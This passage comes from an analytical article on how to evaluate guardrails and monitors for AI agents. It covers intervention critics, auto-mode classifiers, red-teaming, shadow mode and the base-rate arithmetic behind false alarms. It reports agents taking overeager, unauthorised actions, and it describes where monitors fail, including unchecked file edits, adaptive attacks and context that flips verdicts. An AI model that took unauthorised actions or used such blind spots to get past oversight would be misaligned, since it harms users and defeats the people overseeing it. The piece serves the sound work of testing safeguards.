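*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

With the rates above, the critic would help only if the agent failed more than about 53% of the time.

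The condition is harder to meet when the agent is already good. Consider a hypothetical agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and a critic that recovers half of the agent's failures but disrupts a tenth of its successes. Over 1,000 tasks, the critic recovers 50 failures and disrupts 90 successes, which lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points. The critic does more harm than good because the agent has nine times as many successes as failures.

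Vasudev and colleagues found the reverse in a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the critic recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate is above it, so the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The critic helps even though it disrupts more than half of the agent's successes, because the agent rarely succeeds.

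### What the Intervention Paradox experiments found

The critic was a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from agents' trajectories, each labelled by whether the task eventually succeeded. On steps from tasks it hadn't seen, its AUROC was 0.94. This means the critic would give a random step from the failing runs a higher risk score than a random step from the successful runs about 94% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

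The critic intervened when it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted for overconfidence, giving four variants. They tested three models on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (202 tasks), generally running each set three times.

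| Benchmark | Model | Success without critic | Change with critic, worst to best variant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
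| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

The critic didn't raise success in any of the 24 comparisons on HotPotQA and GAIA. MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with a favourable variant, while GLM lost little or nothing.

All the disruptions analysed began in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer immediately. The critic interrupted, Qwen started searching, the critic interrupted the search, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax seems especially prone to this, as the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

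The critic did badly despite an AUROC of 0.94 in testing, partly because AUROC measures how well it ranks steps and doesn't depend on the threshold for intervening. In the pass through 100 questions above, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of them, although only 42 would have failed without it. It therefore raised repeated false alarms on at least 36 runs that would have succeeded. In a separate comparison, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time with no interruptions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when interrupted at random as often as the critic did.

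To see whether a truly accurate critic would help, Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the effect of intervening only on runs that were going to fail. Disruption then falls to zero and the gain is *p·r*. On HotPotQA, the gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing these gains by each model's failure rate shows that even with perfect targeting, a second try would rescue only 11% to 18% of failing runs.

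Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. That gain also assumes perfect judgement of which result is better. The method suits answering questions better than making payments, because an agent can't make a payment twice and then choose between the results.

The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be noise, but much of the other evidence is weak. The researchers estimate that their tests could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. The best ALFWorld gain, 2.8 points, is below the 4-point limit. Its p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test of one variant out of four. If that value is uncorrected, like those in the study's tables, a standard correction for testing four variants would raise it to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

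They also say that their framework correctly predicted the direction of every effect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is true by definition when all three rates come from the same runs. The prediction from the ALFWorld pilot was a real one, since it came before the full test. Its direction was correct, but the same method of undoing actions gained about 2 points instead of the predicted 4.5. Some of the published counts also can't be right. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a clear net gain, but GLM never gained on either benchmark.

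### Why harm needs a separate measure

The critic predicted whether the agent would fail its task, and none of the three benchmarks scored harm. A guardrail against deletions is meant to prevent harm rather than task failure, so counting completed tasks can make it look bad when it works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent deletes them along with a colleague's unfinished work. The run passes a test that only checks whether the old branches are gone. If a guardrail blocks the command and the agent gives up, the run fails the test and is counted as a disruption in the table of recoveries and disruptions, just as it would be if the guardrail had blocked a harmless command.

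In OSGuard, the unguarded agent completed 45 out of 45 and the guarded agent completed 43, so the guardrail would have looked purely harmful if completion were the only measure. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also checked for damage, and found that both agents had the same number of safe completions but the guarded agent had two fewer unsafe ones.

A second measure, the average harm per run with and without the guardrail, fixes this. Harm can be scored on a scale such as Anthropic's or in hours of repair, as in the first example. The invented agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses 40 tasks per thousand. Most companies would accept that loss if the guardrail also prevented two deletions of a live database, but they would gain nothing from it if the guardrail prevented no harm. Whether the guardrail is worth using therefore depends on how much a lost task costs the company, which has to be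 calculated separately.

A guardrail's measured effect also depends on what researchers count as harm. Zhang and colleagues tested their phone guardrail on 110 tasks containing attacks. Attacks that fully succeeded fell from 13 to 3, a drop of 77%. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack as partly successful when the guardrail interrupts it before the damage. Full and partial successes together fell only from 25 to 21, or 16%. The drop in full successes probably matters more to a user worried about stolen money, but a partial success may still have exposed private data.

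### Why RAIL Guard lost no tasks

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, measured both harm and completion and found hardly any conflict between them. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the guardrail. They ran four models through 400 scenarios involving financial transactions, health records, email, files and system administration:

| Condition | Unsafe tool calls executed | Tasks completed |
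|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Check on the agent's text | 8.1% | 71.0% |
| Check on each proposed tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Tool-call check, and the agent revises its plan after a block | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The full system reduced unsafe calls by a third (p = 0.007). The tool-call check alone produced most of that reduction, and the extra benefit of revising the plan could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The rates for individual models are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests they come from 250 runs per model, not 400. If so, unsafe calls fell from 106 to 71 in 1,000 runs.

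The effect varied widely around these averages, depending on the model. The full system cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe calls from 8.0% to 4.4%, but GPT-5.3's only from 16.8% to 14.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the check on text worked best, with a rate of 2.4%, apparently because that model usually doesn't make the call when it refuses in words.

The paper reports completion inconsistently. The text gives 70% to 71% in every condition, but the caption of one chart gives 34% to 38%. Both describe completion as stable, though the caption's range allows for a change of a few points.

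RAIL Guard lost no measurable number of tasks, while the critic lost many. The most important reason is probably that RAIL Guard intervened much less often, so it had fewer chances to disrupt a run. Across the 1,600 runs with plan revision, agents revised a plan only 31 times, whereas the critic intervened at least three times on most of Qwen's questions. Verma and colleagues report false positive rates of about 2%. If that means 2% of harmless runs, then even if every false positive ruined a task, the loss would be at most about 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4 percentage points.

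Another difference is that the critic interrupted steps the agent needed to answer, including correct ones, whereas RAIL Guard interrupted calls that looked dangerous, which legitimate tasks seldom depend on. Each scenario had a safety label, so dangerous requests and legitimate tasks seem to have been largely separate, and an agent can refuse dangerous requests without failing legitimate tasks. Tasks like those in OSGuard, where the dangerous shortcut leads to a legitimate goal, are a harder test of whether making an agent safer means it completes fewer tasks.

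A guardrail can even raise task completion if the unwanted action was what made the task fail. With Zhang and colleagues' phone guardrail, completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 out of 110. Many of the attacks worked by diverting the agent from the user's task. After a block, the agent received an explanation of what it must not do and returned to that task, which it could often finish. The critic's standard warning prompted the agent to reconsider but gave it no information about the right answer.

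## How to estimate effectiveness before deployment

A developer who hasn't yet switched on a guardrail has to predict its effect from tests. Six methods are available, listed here roughly from the least to the most realistic:

| Method | What it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test set | Error rates on the actions somebody collected | Error rates on other actions |
| Replay of logged trajectories | How often the guardrail would have intervened in past work | What the agent does after a block |
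| Simulated tasks | Harm and completion over whole runs | How often such situations occur in real use |
| Red-teaming with held-out attacks | Misses on attacks the developer hasn't seen | What a persistent attacker achieves |
| Shadow mode | How often the guardrail flags current live traffic | What the agent does after a block |
| Paired pilot | The net effect on completed tasks | The effect on rare harms |

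Auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published figures from several of these methods. Anthropic also makes the product and chose which figures to publish, so it is worth checking how strong a conclusion each one supports.

### Labelled test sets

A labelled test set is a collection of actions that somebody has already sorted into harmless and unwanted. The developer runs the guardrail on each action and counts the errors. In March 2026 Anthropic reported results on three sets, both for auto mode's fast filter alone and for the full two-stage check:

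| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, of 52 real overeager actions | Misses, of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage lowers the false positive rate but roughly triples the miss rate.

The size of each set limits how precisely it can measure a rate. A 95% confidence interval shows that precision. About 95% of intervals calculated this way from repeated samples would contain the true rate. For 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. If the 17% means 9 misses in 52 cases, its interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need around 220 cases to narrow that to plus or minus five percentage points. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so at least some of these figures may be averages over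 several runs.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the way Anthropic found the 52 actions may matter more. They came from sessions where an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no action that everyone overlooked. Overlooked actions are probably subtler, and a classifier may well miss a larger share of them.

The synthetic set is large enough that the interval for its 5.7% miss rate is only about 4% to 7%. But its cases are generated attempts to send data outside, such as uploads of sensitive files or pushes to untrusted servers. The classifier missed real overeager actions at three times that rate, so a developer who tested only on the synthetic set would have underestimated how often it misses them.

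*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether OpenAI's Codex may act outside its sandbox. The team measured usability on real requests, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. They measured safety mostly on synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions.

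User approval is an imperfect label for the usability test because users approve nearly everything, so some of the 0.9% of approved requests that Auto-review denied may have been correctly denied. The safety results also depend on which cases are labeled dangerous. Auto-review denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 90.2% once the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI's researchers often judged that the extra cases Auto-review allowed weren't serious enough to block.

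The way a test presents an action can decide the result. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access agent defences leave open, tested auto mode by instructing an agent to propose particular tool calls. When the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When it was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This makes sense because auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of permission, but a tester who didn't know that could have concluded that auto mode blocks nothing.

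### Replay of logged trajectories

In a replay, the developer runs the guardrail over trajectories an agent has already completed. Because the logged actions and their order are realistic, the developer can estimate how often the guardrail would have intervened and at which step. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from its employees' use of Claude Code, so the 0.4% figure has much of the same realism.

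A log can't show what an agent would have done if a guardrail had blocked one of its actions. Suppose an agent deleted a branch at step 6 and finished its task at step 9. If the guardrail flags step 6, the developer still doesn't know whether the agent would have asked the user, deleted the branch with a different command or given up. Steps 7 to 9 don't show this, because the agent took them after deleting the branch.

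Replaying logs is more informative for a guardrail that ends the run, because the agent takes no further steps. *SafeMCP* (2026), which presents a guardrail that filters the tools available to an agent, therefore tested stop-only guardrails on logs from 144 simulated cases, but used live runs to test guardrails that change the agent's next steps. Auto mode denies an action and lets the agent continue, so a replay can estimate its error rates but not its effect on tasks or harm.

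An agent that knows about the guardrail may also behave differently before the guardrail blocks anything. *agent-risk* (2026), a study of how to assess changes to agents, found that replaying old logs gave predictions compatible with the results when the prompt didn't mention the guardrail, but predicted too few aborted runs when the prompt announced it. Old logs are therefore likely to be a less reliable guide if the agent's instructions describe the guardrail.

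### Simulated tasks

A simulated task puts the agent in an imitation of a real environment, where a deletion does no real harm. The developer can run each task with and without the guardrail and inspect the final state, which also reflects how the agent responds when the guardrail blocks an action. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used this method and found that a guardrail with 80% accuracy on single actions barely changed how many full tasks ended safely.

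*Shall We Approve?* tested its own system, Caper, and six existing systems, including auto mode, on 682 tasks that each combined a legitimate programming request with a specific possible harm. Caper runs each command in a sandbox, shows the effects to a model for approval, and undoes the command if the model rejects them. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the existing systems.

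The study also measures false positives, using paired tasks. In 102 further tasks, the user asks the agent to run a project tool whose code secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A guardrail that checks only the command has no basis for blocking one and allowing the other. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, presumably 1 of 102, which would put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 5%. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous versions with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems.

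These results are weak evidence about auto mode as Anthropic deploys it. The researchers replaced its classifier model with one from OpenAI, gpt-5.6-luna, and used a third company's model as the agent. They also built the paired tasks themselves and hid the harm in places where a system that observes effects has a large advantage.

A simulation can't show how often each kind of danger occurs in real use. Planted instructions appear in 275 of the 682 tasks (40%) because the designers chose that number. To predict how much harm a guardrail will prevent, a developer has to combine the simulated results with estimates of those frequencies from real logs.

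A simulation can also fail to elicit any unsafe actions. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 runs in Claude Code without proposing an unauthorised action, even when unprotected. The guardrail therefore had nothing to block, and its effectiveness remained unknown.

### Red-teaming with held-out attacks

In red-teaming, people try to get unwanted actions past the guardrail. The developer then fixes the weaknesses they find, which makes the same attacks useless for measuring progress. A held-out set of attacks solves this problem because the developer never sees them and so can't tune the guardrail to them.

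Anthropic commissioned a two-week pilot of this kind from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo tested the classifier again on the shared attacks and a held-out set. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across the two sets fell from 12% to 7%.

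That combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied. On the held-out set alone, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its original miss rate there was also 12%, the new rate would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%.

Most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. It warns that the attacks were designed to find failures and that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

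Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented its recommendations, but gives no miss rates of its own. It also raises the question of whether a guardrail should step in when an agent writes a risky change or only when the agent executes or publishes it. This affects the miss count, because a tester who expects the earlier block will record a miss where one who expects the later block would not.

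Attackers who adapt succeed more often than the attacks in fixed test sets. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports an attack published in August 2026 that succeeded against auto mode in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs.

### How much zero failures can prove

Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test in July used attacks held out from Anthropic, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the true success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately

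*q* = 3/*n*.

If all 720 attempts are independent, the limit is about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeats of one scenario may nearly always end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results and the limit would be about 4%. The right value is between the two, depending on how similar the repeats are.

The same problem affects many labelled sets. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails take the user's authorisation into account. Its 160 test inputs come from only 40 scenarios, each with four versions of what the user has authorised. A confidence interval that treated all 160 inputs as independent would probably be too narrow.

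A zero from a small sample is even weaker evidence. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes separating an agent's reasoning from its ability to act, reports that its default guardrail blocked none of 50 harmless actions. By the formula above, the true false positive rate could be as high as 6%, which is fifteen times the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode.

A bigger problem with crediting auto mode for the zero successes in 720 attempts is that the attacks rarely succeeded without it. With auto mode off, they succeeded 0.09% of the time, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts across three Claude models. Comparing two successes with none can't show whether auto mode made any difference.

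The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative because its unprotected failure rate was higher. Attacks succeeded 137 times out of 720 (19.0%) with full access and 42 times out of 720 (5.8%) with Auto-review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review and that the attackers optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, so these rates could also change.

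### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the guardrail runs on live traffic and records its decisions but blocks nothing. The developer can then estimate how often it would flag an action, how long each check takes and, after people have reviewed the flagged actions, what share were unwanted. Live traffic comes from the current agent and its users, whereas old logs may come from a model the company no longer runs.

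Misses are much harder to count. In the earlier example of 100,000 tool calls, the guardrail let through 17 unwanted actions among the roughly 99,500 calls it didn't flag. A reviewer who checked a random 1,000 of those calls would most likely find none of the 17, and would need to check about 17,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers can reduce the work by concentrating on risky types of call, such as deletions, but then they learn the miss rate only for those types.

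Shadow mode has the same main limitation as replay, because flagged actions still go ahead. One unwanted plan can also produce several flags in a row, whereas blocking the first flagged action might have led the agent to change its plan. The guardrail provides no protection during the test, so another safeguard, such as human approval, should stay on.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Most Claude Code users' alternative to auto mode was approving actions by hand, so Anthropic also needed to know how well people do that. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an artificial environment and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

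The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts allow a full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A difference of 800 against 6 can't be due to chance. Based on the table, adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers got worse as they saw more prompts, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

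These testers probably cared less than real users would, because they were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose from a deleted database. The 13.6% figure may therefore understate how carefully developers check commands on their own machines, but the 97% approval rate in real use doesn't suggest much scrutiny either.

Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the 89% is based on. If there were 20, each shown to about 50 testers, 89% could mean that auto mode nearly always missed two of them, and a different set of 20 could give a very different result. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike many overeager actions. The study doesn't report false positives, so it can't show by itself that auto mode is better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

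Anthropic also looked at real use between May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones.

This comparison wasn't randomised. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4% with the same amount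 of harm. This could happen if they raised more false alarms in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

The tester study is the stronger evidence that auto mode catches more obvious dangers than inattentive people do. The session data also support this, but would be weak evidence on their own.

### A paired pilot

In a paired pilot, the developer runs the same tasks with and without the guardrail, keeping other conditions as similar as possible. Vasudev and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100 tasks from the intended use and the same form of intervention planned for deployment. The developer records each pair of outcomes, estimates the recovery and disruption rates, and deploys the guardrail only if the agent's failure rate exceeds the break-even point by a safety margin.

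Success rates from small test sets are imprecise. When Claude Opus 5 passed 34 of 45 tasks in one setting of *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of the software around models, the 95% interval was 61% to 86%. Running the same tasks with and without the guardrail helps because the developer can ignore every task that has the same outcome in both runs. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the agent fails eight only with the guardrail and one only without it. If the guardrail had no effect, each of these nine tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 4% of the time. Comparing only the two overall success rates, say 90% and 83%, wouldn't show a statistically significant difference.

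The recovery and disruption rates are less certain than the net change. The 12% recovery rate and 56% disruption rate from the ALFWorld pilot match 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) with only 16 successes, nine of which the critic disrupted. Even if all the runs were independent, the interval would be about 33% to 77% for the disruption rate and about 8% to 18% for the recovery rate. These ranges put the break-even failure rate anywhere from about 64% to 91%. The agent's 89% failure rate falls within that range, so the pilot couldn't rule out that the critic was harmful.

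Luck also creates apparent recoveries and disruptions, since an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next without any guardrail. Vasudev and colleagues report that keeping the better of two runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. This implies that a rerun alone would "recover" about 26% of failures (11 of every 43) and "disrupt" about 19% of successes. The critic's rates in the single pass described earlier were 17% and 19%, so it disrupted no more than a rerun would have, but recovered less. A pilot should therefore include a second run without the guardrail, so that the developer knows how much of each rate is luck.

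A company can't run some tasks twice. For example, it can't refund the same customer both with and without a guardrail. It can instead switch the guardrail on for a random half of tasks, but then it can't compare results on the same task, so it needs many more tasks.

A pilot is too small to measure how well a guardrail protects against rare harm. If each task has 20 tool calls and one call in a thousand is unwanted, 100 tasks will contain about two unwanted calls, and there is about a 13% chance that they contain none. A pilot mainly shows whether the guardrail interferes with ordinary tasks. To test whether it stops unwanted actions, developers need methods that make those actions more frequent, such as labelled sets, simulations and red-teaming.

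### When test data differ from real use

Testing a guardrail on a concentrated set of unwanted actions requires choosing which actions to include, and different choices can give very different estimates of its effectiveness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests with deliberately ambiguous permissions. Its 128 prompts covered four chores: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how vague they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. For example, a user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also holds similarly named jobs the user hasn't authorised it to touch. A fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorised.

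The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised action | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 74% to 87%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, because actions from the same prompt aren't independent.

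Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier because they were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when an agent couldn't find the normal command, it often edited the record directly. Agents made 93 of the 253 changes through file edits. Some real projects also keep operational settings in project files, but the simulated commands may have made direct edits more common than they would normally be.

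The classifier also did badly on the remaining 160 actions. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall it was no better than chance at telling them apart. This was partly because agents retried blocked service restarts, and each retry counted as another false positive.

Auto mode also missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target (interval 83% to 100%) and 78% when it covered a wide range (66% to 89%). Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts more to the size of an operation than to whether the user permitted it. That is plausible, but they call the analysis exploratory, and the two intervals overlap, although the paper says they don't.

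The labels aren't perfect either. A Claude model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. If the same share of all 253 labels were wrong, there would be about 30 errors. Removing 30 misses from the count would still leave a miss rate of about 76%.

The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues emphasise. Anthropic's set contains overeager actions that occurred in ordinary work and that somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that correct classification depended on exactly what the user meant. Anthropic had already found that most of the classifier's misses were in cases like these. Anthropic has given the classifier more information since Ji and colleagues' test in April 2026, so the current version may do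 better.

Auto mode had a small effect on whole tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without it and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128 that could easily be due to chance.

Test data can also mislead when it contains the right actions but leaves out their context. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in chatbots that retrieve documents before they answer. The researchers gave five guardrail models 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with related Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless and the questions were still harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. They changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

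The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3% to 24% between models. Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected, and about 90% of its changes were for the worse, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points (0.24 × 0.9 − 0.24 × 0.1). Guardrails that checked the chatbot's answers changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases, and 64% of a hand-labelled sample of those changes were errors. A single document caused most of the effect. Asking the models to reason harder, or telling them to expect extra context, helped only a little.

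A developer who tested Llama Guard 4 on questions without retrieved documents would have got a correct miss rate, but for a situation that never occurs in a chatbot with retrieval. The study covers text filters, not checks on tool calls, but agents fill their prompts with files and search results, so a guardrail that reads the whole prompt could have the same weakness. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, which should protect it from this problem.

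A mismatch can also raise false positives. When *Parallax* applied its injection classifier to every type of action, the guardrail blocked 18 of 50 harmless actions. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks because it had been trained on the text of prompt injections and misclassified ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks.

Developers can reduce this problem by measuring the miss rate for each kind of unwanted action and weighting the results by how common each kind is in their own logs. If half of a company's unwanted actions resembled Anthropic's 52 cases and half resembled the ambiguous requests, auto mode's expected miss rate would be about 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 81% = 49%. If only a tenth were ambiguous, it would be about 23%. The company's mix of requests would therefore affect the estimate more than the sampling error in either test.

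## What wrongly blocked actions cost

The mix of requests also affects what share of a guardrail's blocks are mistakes. Anthropic reported that auto mode catches 83% of unwanted actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, a guardrail checking a million tool calls, 100 of them dangerous, would make 83 correct blocks and about 4,000 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of blocked actions that were unwanted, would be 83/4,083, or about 2%.

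The guardrail can still be worthwhile. It makes about 48 wrong blocks for every correct one (4,000/83), so it does more good than harm if the harm prevented by one correct block is greater than the harm done by 48 wrong ones. To judge this, a developer needs a rough estimate of both.

### Why rare dangers mean low precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of unwanted actions that the guardrail catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

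precision = *b·t* / (*b·t* + (1 − *b*)·*f*).

With *t* at 83% and *f* at 0.4%, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate once unwanted actions are rare:

| Unwanted actions | Precision | Wrong blocks per correct block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 482 |

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely improves the guardrail's precision. If it caught all 100 in the example, its precision would rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of its blocks to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000.

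Intrusion detectors had this problem long before AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 of those entries and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

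Axelsson worried most about the security officer who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A guardrail that blocks automatically stops the 83 dangerous actions whether or not anybody trusts it. If it instead asked a person about each flagged action, that person would see about 49 flags for every dangerous action and might soon approve flagged actions by habit.

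*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting before responding. Waiting makes sense with an intruder who leaves more traces over time, but it helps less with an agent that can delete a database in one call.

### Wrong blocks over a long session

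If a guardrail wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks and its errors are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 such actions would have at least one action wrongly blocked (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33), as would 87% of sessions with 500.

Wrong blocks are probably not independent, because a guardrail tends to repeat a mistake when the situation repeats. If it wrongly blocks a company's deployment script once, it will probably block that script every time the agent runs it. The false positive rate also depends on the kind of work. Auto mode's rate was about fifty times as high on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote as on ordinary work, partly because agents retried blocked actions.

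When errors cluster like this, fewer sessions are affected, but each affected session has more wrong blocks. A million actions make up 10,000 sessions of 100 actions, with 4,000 wrong blocks between them. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 3,300 sessions, most of them only once. If all the errors fell in 5% of sessions, those 500 sessions would have an average of eight wrong blocks each. So a third is probably too high an estimate of the share of sessions affected, but the overall average of 0.4 wrong blocks per session badly understates how many occur in the affected sessions.

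### The threshold for blocking

The costs of the two kinds of error determine where a developer should set a classifier's threshold. Suppose the classifier's score is the probability *p* that an action is harmful. Let *c* be the cost of a wrong block and *L* the loss that a correct block prevents. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*c*, since it costs something only if the action was harmless. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p·L*. Blocking is cheaper when

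(1 − *p*)·*c* < *p·L*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this rule for any choice with two kinds of error. If preventing one loss is worth a thousand wrong blocks, the guardrail should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even one that is 99% likely to be harmless.

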